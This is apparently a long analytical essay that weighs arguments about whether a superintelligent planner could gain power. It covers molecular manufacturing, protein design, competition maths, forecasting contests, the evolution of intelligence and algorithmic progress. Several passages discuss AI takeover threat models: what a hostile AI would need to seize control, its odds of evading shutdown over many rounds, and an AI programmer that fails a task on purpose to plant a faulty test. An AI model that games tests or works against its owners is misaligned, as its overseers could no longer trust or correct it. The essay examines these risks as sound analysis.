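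The process is still far less reliable than Drexler's machines require. At 93% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is about one in 1,400. Building a 20-million-atom assembler two atoms at a time would take 10 million steps and produce about 700,000 mistakes. At Drexler's error rate of one in 10⁸, nine out of ten such assemblers would contain no mistakes. Correcting errors along the way would help, and in one experiment the company's researchers noticed a stray silicon atom and removed it. The work is also slow, because each tool molecule delivers only one carbon pair and the researchers then have to find another tool molecule.

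### When the calculations were good enough

In the same experiments, either the germanium–carbon bond or the carbon–silicon bond could break when the chip pulled away from the tool. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, calculated their strengths as 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts respectively. The difference, about 0.7 kcal/mol, is smaller than the error chemists usually aim for. It slightly favours the tool keeping its carbon, but on the hydrogen-coated chip the tool nearly always released it. The researchers could not have predicted this from calculated bond strengths.

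On bare silicon, the same tool was unpredictable. It left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The researchers could rarely plan more than about five steps in a row. To make a tool that would only remove silicon, they shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon. The replacement raised the calculated strength of the bond inside the tool to 5.488 electronvolts. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 degrees above absolute zero, though 163 successes can't rule out a failure rate of 1 or 2%. The team used the new tool to remove about ten atoms in an L shape.

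A planner can therefore do more with imperfect calculations if it looks for designs where the competing outcomes are far apart. This supports the reader who suggested keeping to predictable designs. It gives less support to skipping the laboratory, because the researchers learned from experiments which reactions competed and how often each one occurred.

### The route through biology

Progress has been much faster in protein engineering. Drexler's 2003 letter also named it as a way to start, and Yudkowsky's older scenario begins with proteins. Cells already make proteins from DNA sequences, so a designer can send a sequence to a company and test the resulting protein within weeks.

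The easiest task is to design a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cell. In 2022, David Baker's laboratory, which had designed Top7, had to test 15,000 to 100,000 designs per target, and for most targets fewer than 1% worked. A year later the laboratory published RFdiffusion, an AI program that starts with a random cloud of atoms and gradually turns it into a protein, much as image generators turn noise into pictures. In the main test, the laboratory tried 95 designs for each of five targets. At least one design worked for every target, and 19% worked overall. In 2025 another program, BindCraft, succeeded with between 10% and 100% of its designs, depending on the target.

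Antibodies are harder to design because they bind with flexible loops. The company Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that 16% of the antibodies its AI designed bound to their targets. It tested at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found a working antibody for half of the targets in one round of testing.

Enzymes are harder still, since they have to hold several atoms in exactly the right places during a reaction. When Baker's laboratory designed enzymes that give off light, 3 of the first 7,648 designs worked. The researchers then used what they had learned to design 46 enzymes for a second light-emitting chemical, and 2 worked.

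Enzyme design also takes fewer rounds of mutation and selection in the laboratory than it once did. Researchers often test design methods on a simple reaction called the Kemp elimination. In 2013 a group used 17 rounds to improve a weak computer-designed enzyme for this reaction until it could perform about 700 reactions a second. In 2025 Sarel Fleishman's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel designed one that performed 30 a second, a typical rate for natural enzymes, without any of these rounds. However, the Kemp elimination has only one step. Baker's laboratory also designed enzymes that year for a reaction with several steps, the splitting of esters, but tested them on esters that break easily.

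These large gains from better computation came in a field with an unusual amount of data, so they don't show that someone could design an unfamiliar kind of machine equally well.

### From a protein to an assembler

A designed binder sticks to one target, and a designed enzyme speeds up one reaction. A programmable assembler must also read instructions, fetch the right part, put it in the right place and move on to the next one, powered by some energy source. The ribosome does all of this. In bacteria, it reads a copy of a gene and adds 10 to 20 amino acids to a protein every second, with about one mistake in several thousand. It has more than 50 proteins and several long strands of RNA, but it can only make chains from a small set of building blocks.

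Designers have made some of the simpler parts. In 2022 Baker's laboratory built protein rings that fit around protein axles, but the rings turn at random because nothing drives them. titotal describes a molecular arm, made by a British team, that picks up a small molecule on one side and puts it down on the other. Changes in acidity drive the arm, so someone has to change the solution for each movement.

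titotal also doubts that a soft biological machine would help with the next stage. If a rigid microscope under computer control has trouble putting a carbon pair in the right place, an arm made of protein would probably do worse. A defender could reply that proteins might build something slightly stiffer, which could then build something stiffer again, much as hand axes eventually led to lathes. Nobody has worked out such a series of steps in enough detail for anyone to test it.

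Molecular machines would face further difficulties outside the laboratory. *Grey goo is unlikely*, an essay about microscopic machines that copy themselves, points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A machine that needed a rare element would be limited in the same way wherever nobody supplied that element. Drexler's factory would not have this problem, because its owners would supply its materials.

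### Computing, experiments or money?

Some of the obstacles were computational. Two simulations of the same carbon tool produced opposite results, and the calculated bond strengths in CBN Nano's first tool were too close together to be useful. Faster and more accurate methods would have helped with both problems. In protein design, better programs reduced the number of tests from thousands to dozens.

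The trouble with diamond was experimental, and so is much of CBN Nano's remaining work, such as supplying fresh tools faster and finding out why a few per cent of its attempts fail. The researchers could neither repeat nor explain some of the failures, and a planner would need more trials to learn what caused them. Automated equipment could probably run those trials much faster than people do.

A lack of effort may explain as much of the delay as either of these. The Nanofactory Collaboration had only one experimental team, which gave up on diamond after ten months. titotal's estimate of 60 years was based on research continuing at the same rate. CBN Nano placed its first carbon pairs on a budget that was small by the standards of biology. Replacing the Protein Data Bank, the archive used to train AlphaFold, would cost an estimated 20 billion US dollars, more than a hundred times the cost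 of CBN Nano's whole project. Nobody knows how far mechanosynthesis would have got with similar funding.

Yudkowsky and Soares's view that building molecular machines is mostly a "cognitive challenge" fits proteins fairly well, at least for binders. It fits mechanosynthesis less well so far, but that evidence comes from a few dozen people working with slow equipment. A planner with a thousand automated microscopes could collect the missing measurements far sooner, though it would first have to get someone to build them.

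## Would a better planner get its way among other people and machines?

Unlike carbon atoms, people react to an engineer's intentions. A company that wants to fill a desert with solar factories may face landowners who hold out for more money and rivals who want the same silicon. If two equally good planners want opposite things, at least one must fail, as in the Game of Life.

### Foresight in a noisy world

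In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman accept that AI will far outperform today's people in many fields. But they doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

Barak and Edelman's argument depends on how far ahead a goal lies. A short-term goal, such as designing a bridge, produces something people can judge on its own merits, but a long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over a decade, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has tried it. An AI adviser can justify a proposal by predicting a measurable result, such as winning customers by selling at a loss. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy with no short justification, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only to someone who has worked through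 a huge number of possible moves and replies. Barak and Edelman think such strategies would rarely succeed outside games, because the world is so unpredictable that, beyond some point, a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

Barak and Edelman use scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests as evidence. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or about the 80th percentile. Doctors averaged 1.2 above, or about the 88th percentile, but earned a third as much as the chief executives. If processing information quickly were the key to leading a company, Barak and Edelman would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1%.

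This is weak evidence about AI. In the same data, heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees averaged only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, so scores do rise with firm size. The data also describe who gets the job, who may not be the person who would do it best, and they cover only the narrow range of human ability.

The argument also assumes that people will have short-term AI about as capable as any part of a long-term system. Barak and Edelman expect developers to build such AI because it is easier to train. Suppose an AI gets a reward only for completing a task, and each step has a 5% chance of ending in failure. The AI will earn the reward in about 60% of ten-step tasks but only 0.6% of hundred-step tasks, so the longer tasks give it far fewer successes to learn from.

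They add that short-term training shouldn't produce long-term goals unless those goals help with the training tasks. Their example is an AI programmer that learns to pass the tests for one task at a time and later writes some of the tests itself. It could fail one task on purpose to plant a faulty test that makes later tasks easier, but nothing in its training rewarded that kind of sacrifice. The example depends on developers continuing to reward each short task separately. But a company that wants an AI to run a year-long project has a reason to reward its overall result.

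A reader of the essay objects that an AI needs only one long strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails. Another reader points out that scientists also depend on long-term plans. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned the outline into a proof.

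A planner can also revise its strategy every week instead of foreseeing everything, as pinball players keep correcting the ball's path. This is a good reply to the claim that chaos makes strategy useless. But if success comes from many good short-range decisions, people with good short-range AI can make them as well.

### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Those tools now include AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent than those people.

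They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing, but think people can stop a capable system from gaining dangerous amounts of power, using methods such as audits, limits on what each system can access, and automatic cut-offs. They consider chess a misleading example because it rewards fast calculation, which they think few real tasks require. They expect that trained humans are already close to the best possible performance at forecasting elections and at persuading people to act against their own interests.

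Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the persuasion tests in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of these tests participants gave up nothing, and in others they gave up at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we can learn little from this about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous, but it doesn't show that an AI couldn't.

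In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, a 2022 exchange on Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an "all-powerful elixir." He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so a basketball strategy that is clever under professional rules can be stupid under college rules. He therefore expects ever better gadgets but no all-purpose superintelligence.

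Aaronson replies by imagining a computer simulation of Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than the original. He then adds other geniuses and thousands of copies of each, and argues that together they would soon lead the world intellectually, even if humans still had to carry out their ideas. Pinker answers that Einstein's plan for world peace was a world government, and that a faster Einstein would only have produced this impractical advice sooner.

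Aaronson's example shows that an AI could be far better than people at science without having any mysterious power. Pinker's answer is more relevant to politics, because brilliance in physics evidently doesn't bring political judgement. His objection would be weaker against an AI that had also learned from a great many negotiations and elections.

### Small advantages over many rounds

Gwern thinks that, especially in competition, a slightly better solution can bring a much greater reward, and slightly greater rewards can matter a lot in the long run. This contradicts steps 4 and 5 of the argument that Gwern reconstructs. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second and still take the whole prize. In 2016 the best chess program, Komodo, had a rating that gave it an expected score of about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If Komodo won 94% of games and lost the rest, it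 would win 99.8% of five-game matches, although the expected score actually counts a draw as half a win.

Much smaller advantages also add up. Suppose two sides compete in a series of independent rounds, and whoever wins more rounds wins overall. The table gives the better side's chance of winning overall.

| Rounds | 51% chance per round | 55% chance per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% |
| 101 | 58% | 84% |
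| 1,001 | 74% | 99.9% |
| 10,001 | 98% | Almost 100% |

This happens because the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. With a 55% chance of winning each round, the better side can expect about 551 wins in 1,001 rounds, and luck typically changes that by about 16. The better side would lose overall only if it won about 50 fewer rounds than expected. To have a 99% chance of winning overall, it needs about 540 rounds if its chance per round is 55%, but about 13,500 if its chance is 51%.

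Trading shares and bidding for thousands of small contracts are fairly similar to this, because they have many rounds and no single loss is serious. Wars and elections are much less similar, because they have few decisive rounds and the result of one changes the conditions of the next. A losing side may also copy what the winner does, which reduces the winner's advantage.

Starting resources can matter more than skill. Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner one unit of money, and they play until one side has nothing left. If both start with 100 units, a player who wins 51% of rounds has a 98% chance of taking everything. If that player starts with one unit and the opponent has 99, the chance is only 4%. Even a player who wins 55% of rounds would have only an 18% chance, because a player with so little money can easily go broke after a few early losses. If the 55% player starts with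 ten units against 90, the chance rises to 87%. The example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power, but it also shows that a little capital can greatly improve a skilled player's chances.

Repetition can also hurt the better planner. If an AI is working against its owners' wishes and has a 1% chance of being caught and shut down in each round, it has less than a 0.5% chance of surviving 540 rounds.

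Gwern gives two further reasons why small advantages matter. Some results depend on several stages whose effects multiply, so a team that is 10% better at each of seven stages produces nearly twice as much. Software is also easy to copy. Training a champion human Go player takes more than 15 years, but anyone who has AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can run another copy on another computer. Copies could fight thousands of rounds at once, so the process need not take long. But copies of one planner would tend to make the same mistakes. If they all misjudged how a government would react, they could all lose, and the calculation in the table would no longer apply.

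### What forecasting contests show

Choosing a strategy involves predicting what other people will do, and forecasting contests measure that ability. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, who forecast events such as whether an American state would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 developing the winner. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that a bot using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th out of 551 in the summer 2025 cup.

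Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

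In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that AI relies too much on market prices and so overreacts to news whenever the markets do. The company has not seen AI match its superforecasters in its work for clients, but concedes that the sample is small.

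These results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting politics, but they don't confirm it, because the bots have only just caught up. If humans are near the limit, the bots' scores should level off soon. The small change between spring and summer could be the start of that or chance.

Prices set by many competing traders may already be hard to improve on. *The copier line* finds that, of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price they could see, and none demonstrably did better. But Hindustan Times reports that one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI could earn.

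Barak and Edelman's argument depends on how much skill helps with longer-range forecasts. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Accuracy fell with time for both groups, but for questions of this kind, skill still helped most of a year ahead. That advantage may disappear at longer range, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that experts' political forecasts were close to chance about five years ahead.

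No comparable data exist for AI over several years. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks people still forecast better than AI over longer periods, but AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. Developers can test an AI on old questions by giving it only the information available at the time, provided its training data didn't include the answers.

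Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) attributes the bots' success mainly to research. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take the article's author, an experienced forecaster, a week. For example, it can read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This fits Barak and Edelman's picture fairly well, because both sides in a contest can buy such research. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, provides a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars.

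### When rivals have AI too

Chess ratings give a rough idea of how much a rival's AI would reduce a planner's advantage. Komodo's rating was 476 points above Carlsen's. If Carlsen had played the moves of a program rated 50 points below Komodo, Komodo's expected score would have fallen from 94% to 57%. But a side with a 57% chance of winning each round still has a 92% chance of winning most of 101 rounds, so rivals are safe in a long contest only if their AI is very nearly as good as the planner's.

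In this example Carlsen contributes nothing. Teams of people and programs used to beat programs alone, but Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the people no longer help. So people may keep up only by following AI advice they can't fully check, which requires that the AI actually be working for them. Adding more AI advisers would offer little protection if they were all copies of the same system and shared its faults.

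Some defences don't require anyone to outthink the attacker. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI to write software with a mathematical proof that it meets its security requirements. The proof would protect against both AI attackers and human criminals, however clever, as long as the requirements covered the right things.

The AI Futures Project doubts that rivals will stay close. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself so effectively that present estimates of its limits become irrelevant. If one developer reached that stage well before the others, everyone else's short-term AI could be too weak to matter. Barak has also become more worried. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* describes Barak's later view that AIs that do what people intend must stay ahead of those that don't, and that on the current path people would quickly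 lose control.

### What a program needs from the physical world

A planner that starts as software needs computers and electricity. To fill a desert with solar factories, it also needs land, machinery and someone to install the first factory. Barak and Edelman list what a hostile AI might have to do to take over the world, including setting up companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without anyone noticing.

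Without a body, software can already trade, write contracts and send instructions to laboratories, and it can hire people if someone gives it access to money. But accounts and companies generally need a legal owner, and suppliers can refuse an order. Each step also gives other people a chance to notice what the software is doing.

These obstacles mostly disappear when powerful people want what the planner is doing. An energy company would gladly provide land, lawyers and robots to an AI that could build cheap solar factories, so the planner would need no secret strategy. It would still have to wait for permits and deliveries. Narayanan told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that so many bottlenecks lie between better AI and its effects on the world that the changes will take decades. A delay that long is more plausible for hospitals than for a factory on empty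 land that can build most of its own successors.

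## What does the evolution of intelligence say about how hard the algorithm is to find?

Premise 5 holds that people, or machines working for them, could soon find a short, fast planner. The usual argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and the last stretch, from the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, took only about six million years, so people searching on purpose should do better. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes an early version by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pointed out in 1976 that birds, bats and insects had shown flight to be possible long before engineers managed it.

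### A slow and blind search

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses standard genetics formulas to show how slow evolution is. A new mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population, and doing so takes around 875 generations in a population of 500,000. If a mutation helps only in combination with another, selection doesn't favor it until the other is common. At 25 years per generation, six million years is enough for about 270 such improvements in a row, although many unrelated ones could spread at the same time. Yudkowsky thinks this is why human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains rather than a new organ.

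Evolution also can't aim at a design whose early stages are useless. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are efficient but hardly ever appear in living things. An engineer can imagine a whole wheel before making any of it. Yudkowsky therefore expects each stage of intelligence to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, although evolution has a head start of hundreds of millions of years. He also expects no slowdown near the human level, because evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans. It would therefore be astonishing if engineers needed 80 years to match *Homo erectus* and another 90 to match us.

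Early humans may have competed with their brains much more than their ancestors did. If so, there was an unusual amount of selection for intelligence in the last few million years. Yudkowsky accepts this but replies that each mutation still had to bring a real advantage, or it would probably have died out. His reply is weaker if being slightly cleverer than a rival brought much greater success in finding mates, which he concedes is possible.

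Engineers could also try to repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating them for a billion years, at 1,000 operations per neuron per second, would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations, more than 10¹⁹ times as many as GPT-4's training took. Engineers could leave out a lot, such as the evolution of immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom can't tell whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. The argument from evolution is therefore much stronger if engineers have better methods than evolution's.

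### Only the winners can ask

Shulman and Bostrom's main objection is that evolution may have been extremely lucky. Human-level intelligence might develop on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who wonders how likely it was lives on a planet where it did develop, just as everyone in a survey of lottery winners has won, whatever the odds were.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises an objection to this kind of reasoning by Whitmire, who argues that evidence is still informative even if people already have it. Life on Earth is more likely if life starts easily, so its existence should be evidence that life does start easily. This would clearly be right if someone had picked the Earth at random and then checked it for life, but nobody picked it that way.

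Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the selection effect. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers who exist. The mere existence of humans is then no evidence for either the easy theory or the hard one. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour theories on which more observers like them exist. This multiplies the odds of the easy theory over the hard one by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which no fossil evidence could outweigh. But under the same assumption, anyone who thinks there is even a tiny chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must become certain that they do. It seems unwise to rest a claim about biology on such a principle, so evidence that also counts under self-sampling is more useful.

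### Evenly spaced luck

The dates of major events in evolution are evidence of this kind. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that intelligent life depends on a few hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Most planets never complete them. On the rare planet that does, a hard step is about as likely to have happened at one time as at another, so the dates of n hard steps behave like n random points on a line, which on average divide it into n + 1 equal parts. A step that normally takes ten billion years and one that normally takes ten trillion look the same, because observers appear only where both happened unusually fast.

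Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, suggests that there were six steps. If the Earth is habitable from 4.6 billion years ago until a billion years from now, six steps divide those 5.6 billion years into seven gaps averaging 0.8 billion years each.

| Step | Predicted average date (billions of years ago) | Date in Carter's list (billions of years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 3.8 | Before 3.5 |
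| Photosynthesising bacteria | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Cells with nuclei | 2.2 | 1.8 to 2.5 |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Large animals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Humans | 0.2 in the future | Now |

The match is weak evidence because individual dates in this model typically differ from the average by 0.7 to 1 billion years, and because Carter chose six steps partly because that number fits the fossils. His original estimate was one or two steps, because scientists then thought the Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years.

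In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) consider four of the steps without assuming they were hard. They start out uncertain of even the order of magnitude of each step's usual waiting time, and conclude that the waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps enormously. However, their starting assumptions already give weight to enormous waiting times, and the dates can't rule them out. They say that much more conservative starting assumptions could reverse the conclusion, as could evidence that the steps happened more than once.

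### Waiting for oxygen

Carter argued that if intelligence were easy to evolve, it should have appeared much earlier. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for the delay. People need air with more than half as much oxygen as today's, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. Large animals and cells with nuclei need less, but there was probably too little even for them during the first half of that history.

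Carter had already answered a version of this, arguing that living things produced the oxygen, so its rise could itself have resulted from a hard step. Mills and colleagues reply that once bacteria began releasing oxygen, its build-up was probably just a matter of time.

They also question the main reason for thinking these steps improbable, which is that each seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out, or the first to take it may have left no room for others. For example, biologists long believed that complex cells had only once acquired photosynthetic parts by absorbing bacteria, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably not know about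 them.

Mills and colleagues suggest testing the hard-steps model by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres on planets around other stars, and they don't claim to have disproved it. If they are right, the late arrival of humans is no longer a reason to think that evolution was lucky. But intelligence could still be hard for evolution to find, since oxygen explains only when it became possible.

### Crows and octopuses

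Intelligent observers will always find that their own ancestors evolved intelligence, even if that was very unlikely. The same isn't true of other animals, so Shulman and Bostrom treat clever animals outside the human line as fair evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolution went from worms to tool users several times, so that step probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

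The evidence has limits. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and perhaps some other lucky feature nobody has identified. A crow's brain may also be a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, as a chess program is on the way to general AI. No other living species has reached the human level, although humans may have prevented this by taking over the niche. In a set of slides, Shulman concludes that if luck was necessary, it came either in the brain design of the common ancestor or in the step up from animals like chimpanzees, crows and octopuses.

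Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues conjecture in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) that language was one such step. A code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so the two had to develop together. Even if they are right, AI developers didn't have to repeat the step, because they could train their systems on language that already existed.

The hard-steps model also limits how much evolution could have depended on luck in the last six million years. Suppose only an animal much like our common ancestor with chimpanzees could take the final step, and complex life has 600 million years left. The step could then have happened at any time in a window of 606 million years, and the chance of it happening in the first six million is about 1%. Shulman and Bostrom allow at most one hard step since the split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thinks the period is too short for even one,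 and that any hidden obstacle probably lies below mouse-level intelligence.

### The hard module

In the essay *Computation complexity of AGI design*, the pseudonymous writer Squark conjectures that any program with general intelligence has high Levin complexity (its length plus the logarithm of the time needed to produce it), and that the work of finding a good one grows exponentially with its length. Squark's reasons are mostly analogies. A general intelligence would be a "magic wand", since people could hand it all their other problems, and mathematics tends to rule out methods that solve everything. Solomonoff induction with a time limit of T takes about T × 2^T steps, but would become manageable for a machine that could solve NP-complete problems instantly. Squark argues that the existence of humans doesn't refute the conjecture, because in an infinite universe evolution would produce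 intelligence somewhere by chance.

This works even if the program is short. The odds of guessing about 3,300 bits, or 415 bytes, on the first attempt are one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that at most 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived on Earth. With one guess each, that many creatures could have found only about 133 bits. The difficulty of finding the program depends on whether partly correct versions are useful, because natural selection can build up even a very long program if each small addition helps.

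To reconcile the conjecture with the speed of recent human evolution, *Computation complexity of AGI design* divides intelligence into two modules. Natural selection can gradually improve the easy module, E. The hard module, H, contains most of the complexity and appeared by sheer luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. Until then, an early form of E had worked with a crude substitute for H that could handle only a narrow range of problems. Once H replaced the substitute, natural selection quickly adapted E to work with it, which produced the fast progress of the last six million years.

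This avoids the 1% problem only if H could have appeared much earlier. Squark looks for a possible prerequisite for H that evolved shortly before it, and finds hands, which are about 100 million years old. If trees will last for another 600 million years, H could have appeared at any time in a 700-million-year window and did so in roughly the first seventh, which isn't unlikely enough to rule out the story.

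Squark concluded that nobody would find H from scratch, and that engineers would have to copy it from the brain and could then improve only E. Squark expected the first superhuman intelligence to come from a government project on the scale of the Apollo programme.

One commenter pointed out that a problem can be exponentially hard in general and still be manageable up to the human level, and Squark agreed. Another observed that random strings have the greatest possible complexity, yet anyone can produce one by tossing coins. Squark replied that the conjecture concerns Levin complexity, but random strings also have high Levin complexity. The coin-toss objection is a good one, because complexity makes a program hard to find only if very few programs would work. Other commenters argued that engineers need a program as good as a person, not the best possible one.

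Another objection was that computers were already better than people at chess, which chimpanzees can't play, but couldn't recognise objects in a jungle as chimpanzees do. If the hard module is what separates humans from chimpanzees, chimpanzees' skills should have been easier to program than chess.

### AI without a copied brain

In the same discussion, Squark said that narrow AI fails at creative tasks such as proving theorems and formulating theories of physics, and saw no practical way to invent the brain's rules of thumb without copying them. Aaronson reported that AI systems proved the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP in October and November 2026. Nobody scanned a brain to build these systems, so the prediction that copying brains would come first was wrong, at least for mathematical research.

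The mistake in the conjecture seems to be the assumption that a program has to be found by guessing. Training improves a model's weights a little at a time, and a partly correct model is already useful, so developers don't have to guess the weights. Even a training run a thousand times larger than GPT-4's would take about 10¹⁶ times less computing than Shulman and Bostrom's figures imply for repeating evolution.

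A defender could reply that the models copied H indirectly, because human brains wrote the training text. This is partly fair, and nobody has shown that the same methods would produce a research mathematician without human-written text. But if ordinary text is enough to recover H, H is no obstacle for engineers, who have plenty of text. The defender could also say that today's systems still lack H, which would fit Byrnes's view that an important algorithm is missing. That remains possible, but only if research-level mathematics doesn't require H.

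Yudkowsky's version has done better, because engineers did in decades much of what took evolution hundreds of millions of years. He described AI as moving up a scale from lizard to mouse to chimpanzee to human, though he added in a footnote that AI might get far ahead of lizards in some ways while missing something that mice have. Engineers reached these abilities in a different order from evolution. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but computers couldn't reliably tell cats from dogs in photographs until the 2010s. The time evolution took over each stage is therefore a poor guide to which abilities engineers will find difficult.

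## How fast is AI research finding better algorithms?

Researchers have tried to measure how quickly engineers find better methods. They usually track algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. This matters for premise 5 because a field whose methods improve quickly is more likely to come across a short, fast planner soon.

### Matching old results with less computing

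The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick an old result and see how little computing could match it later. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) for AlexNet, a network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 researchers could match its accuracy with 44 times less computing, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

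Language models have improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results from hundreds of models and fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its size, the amount of text it learned from and the year. They attributed to better algorithms any improvement over the years that size and amount of text did not account for. They found that the computing needed for a given accuracy fell by a factor of 2.8 a year between 2012 and 2023, or about 22,000 in all.

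Newer estimates are mostly higher. Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, and cite an estimate of 6 times based on comparing recent models across many tests. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates of 3.5 and 10 times for the whole process of making a model, including the later stages of training. They warn that companies have released little information about computing since 2024. After four years, matching the results of a $100 million training run would cost $1.2 million at a rate of 3 times a year, $77,000 at 6, and $10,000 at 10, even if chips got no cheaper.

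These figures all leave out abilities that no earlier method had. An old method might need an astronomical amount of computing to match a new ability, so Hernandez and Brown think efficiency figures may greatly understate progress. A general planner would be a new ability, so we couldn't predict when one will arrive even from a perfectly accurate rate for old abilities.

### A few ideas or many?

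Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

Researchers trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. Multiplying the separate savings predicted that a modern model would be about 22 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer. In practice it was only 8 times as efficient, because the improvements partly did the same job.

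Then they compared the two designs at different sizes. For an easy target, the transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM, and for a harder one 29 times less. Extending the trend to the much larger models of 2023 gives these savings:

| Change | Saving at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352 times |
| Increasing training text in step with model size | 3.7 times |
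| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |

Together, these changes give a gain of about 3,400 times, and the first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At small sizes, all the improvements that could be tested or found in the literature gave a combined gain of less than 100 times.

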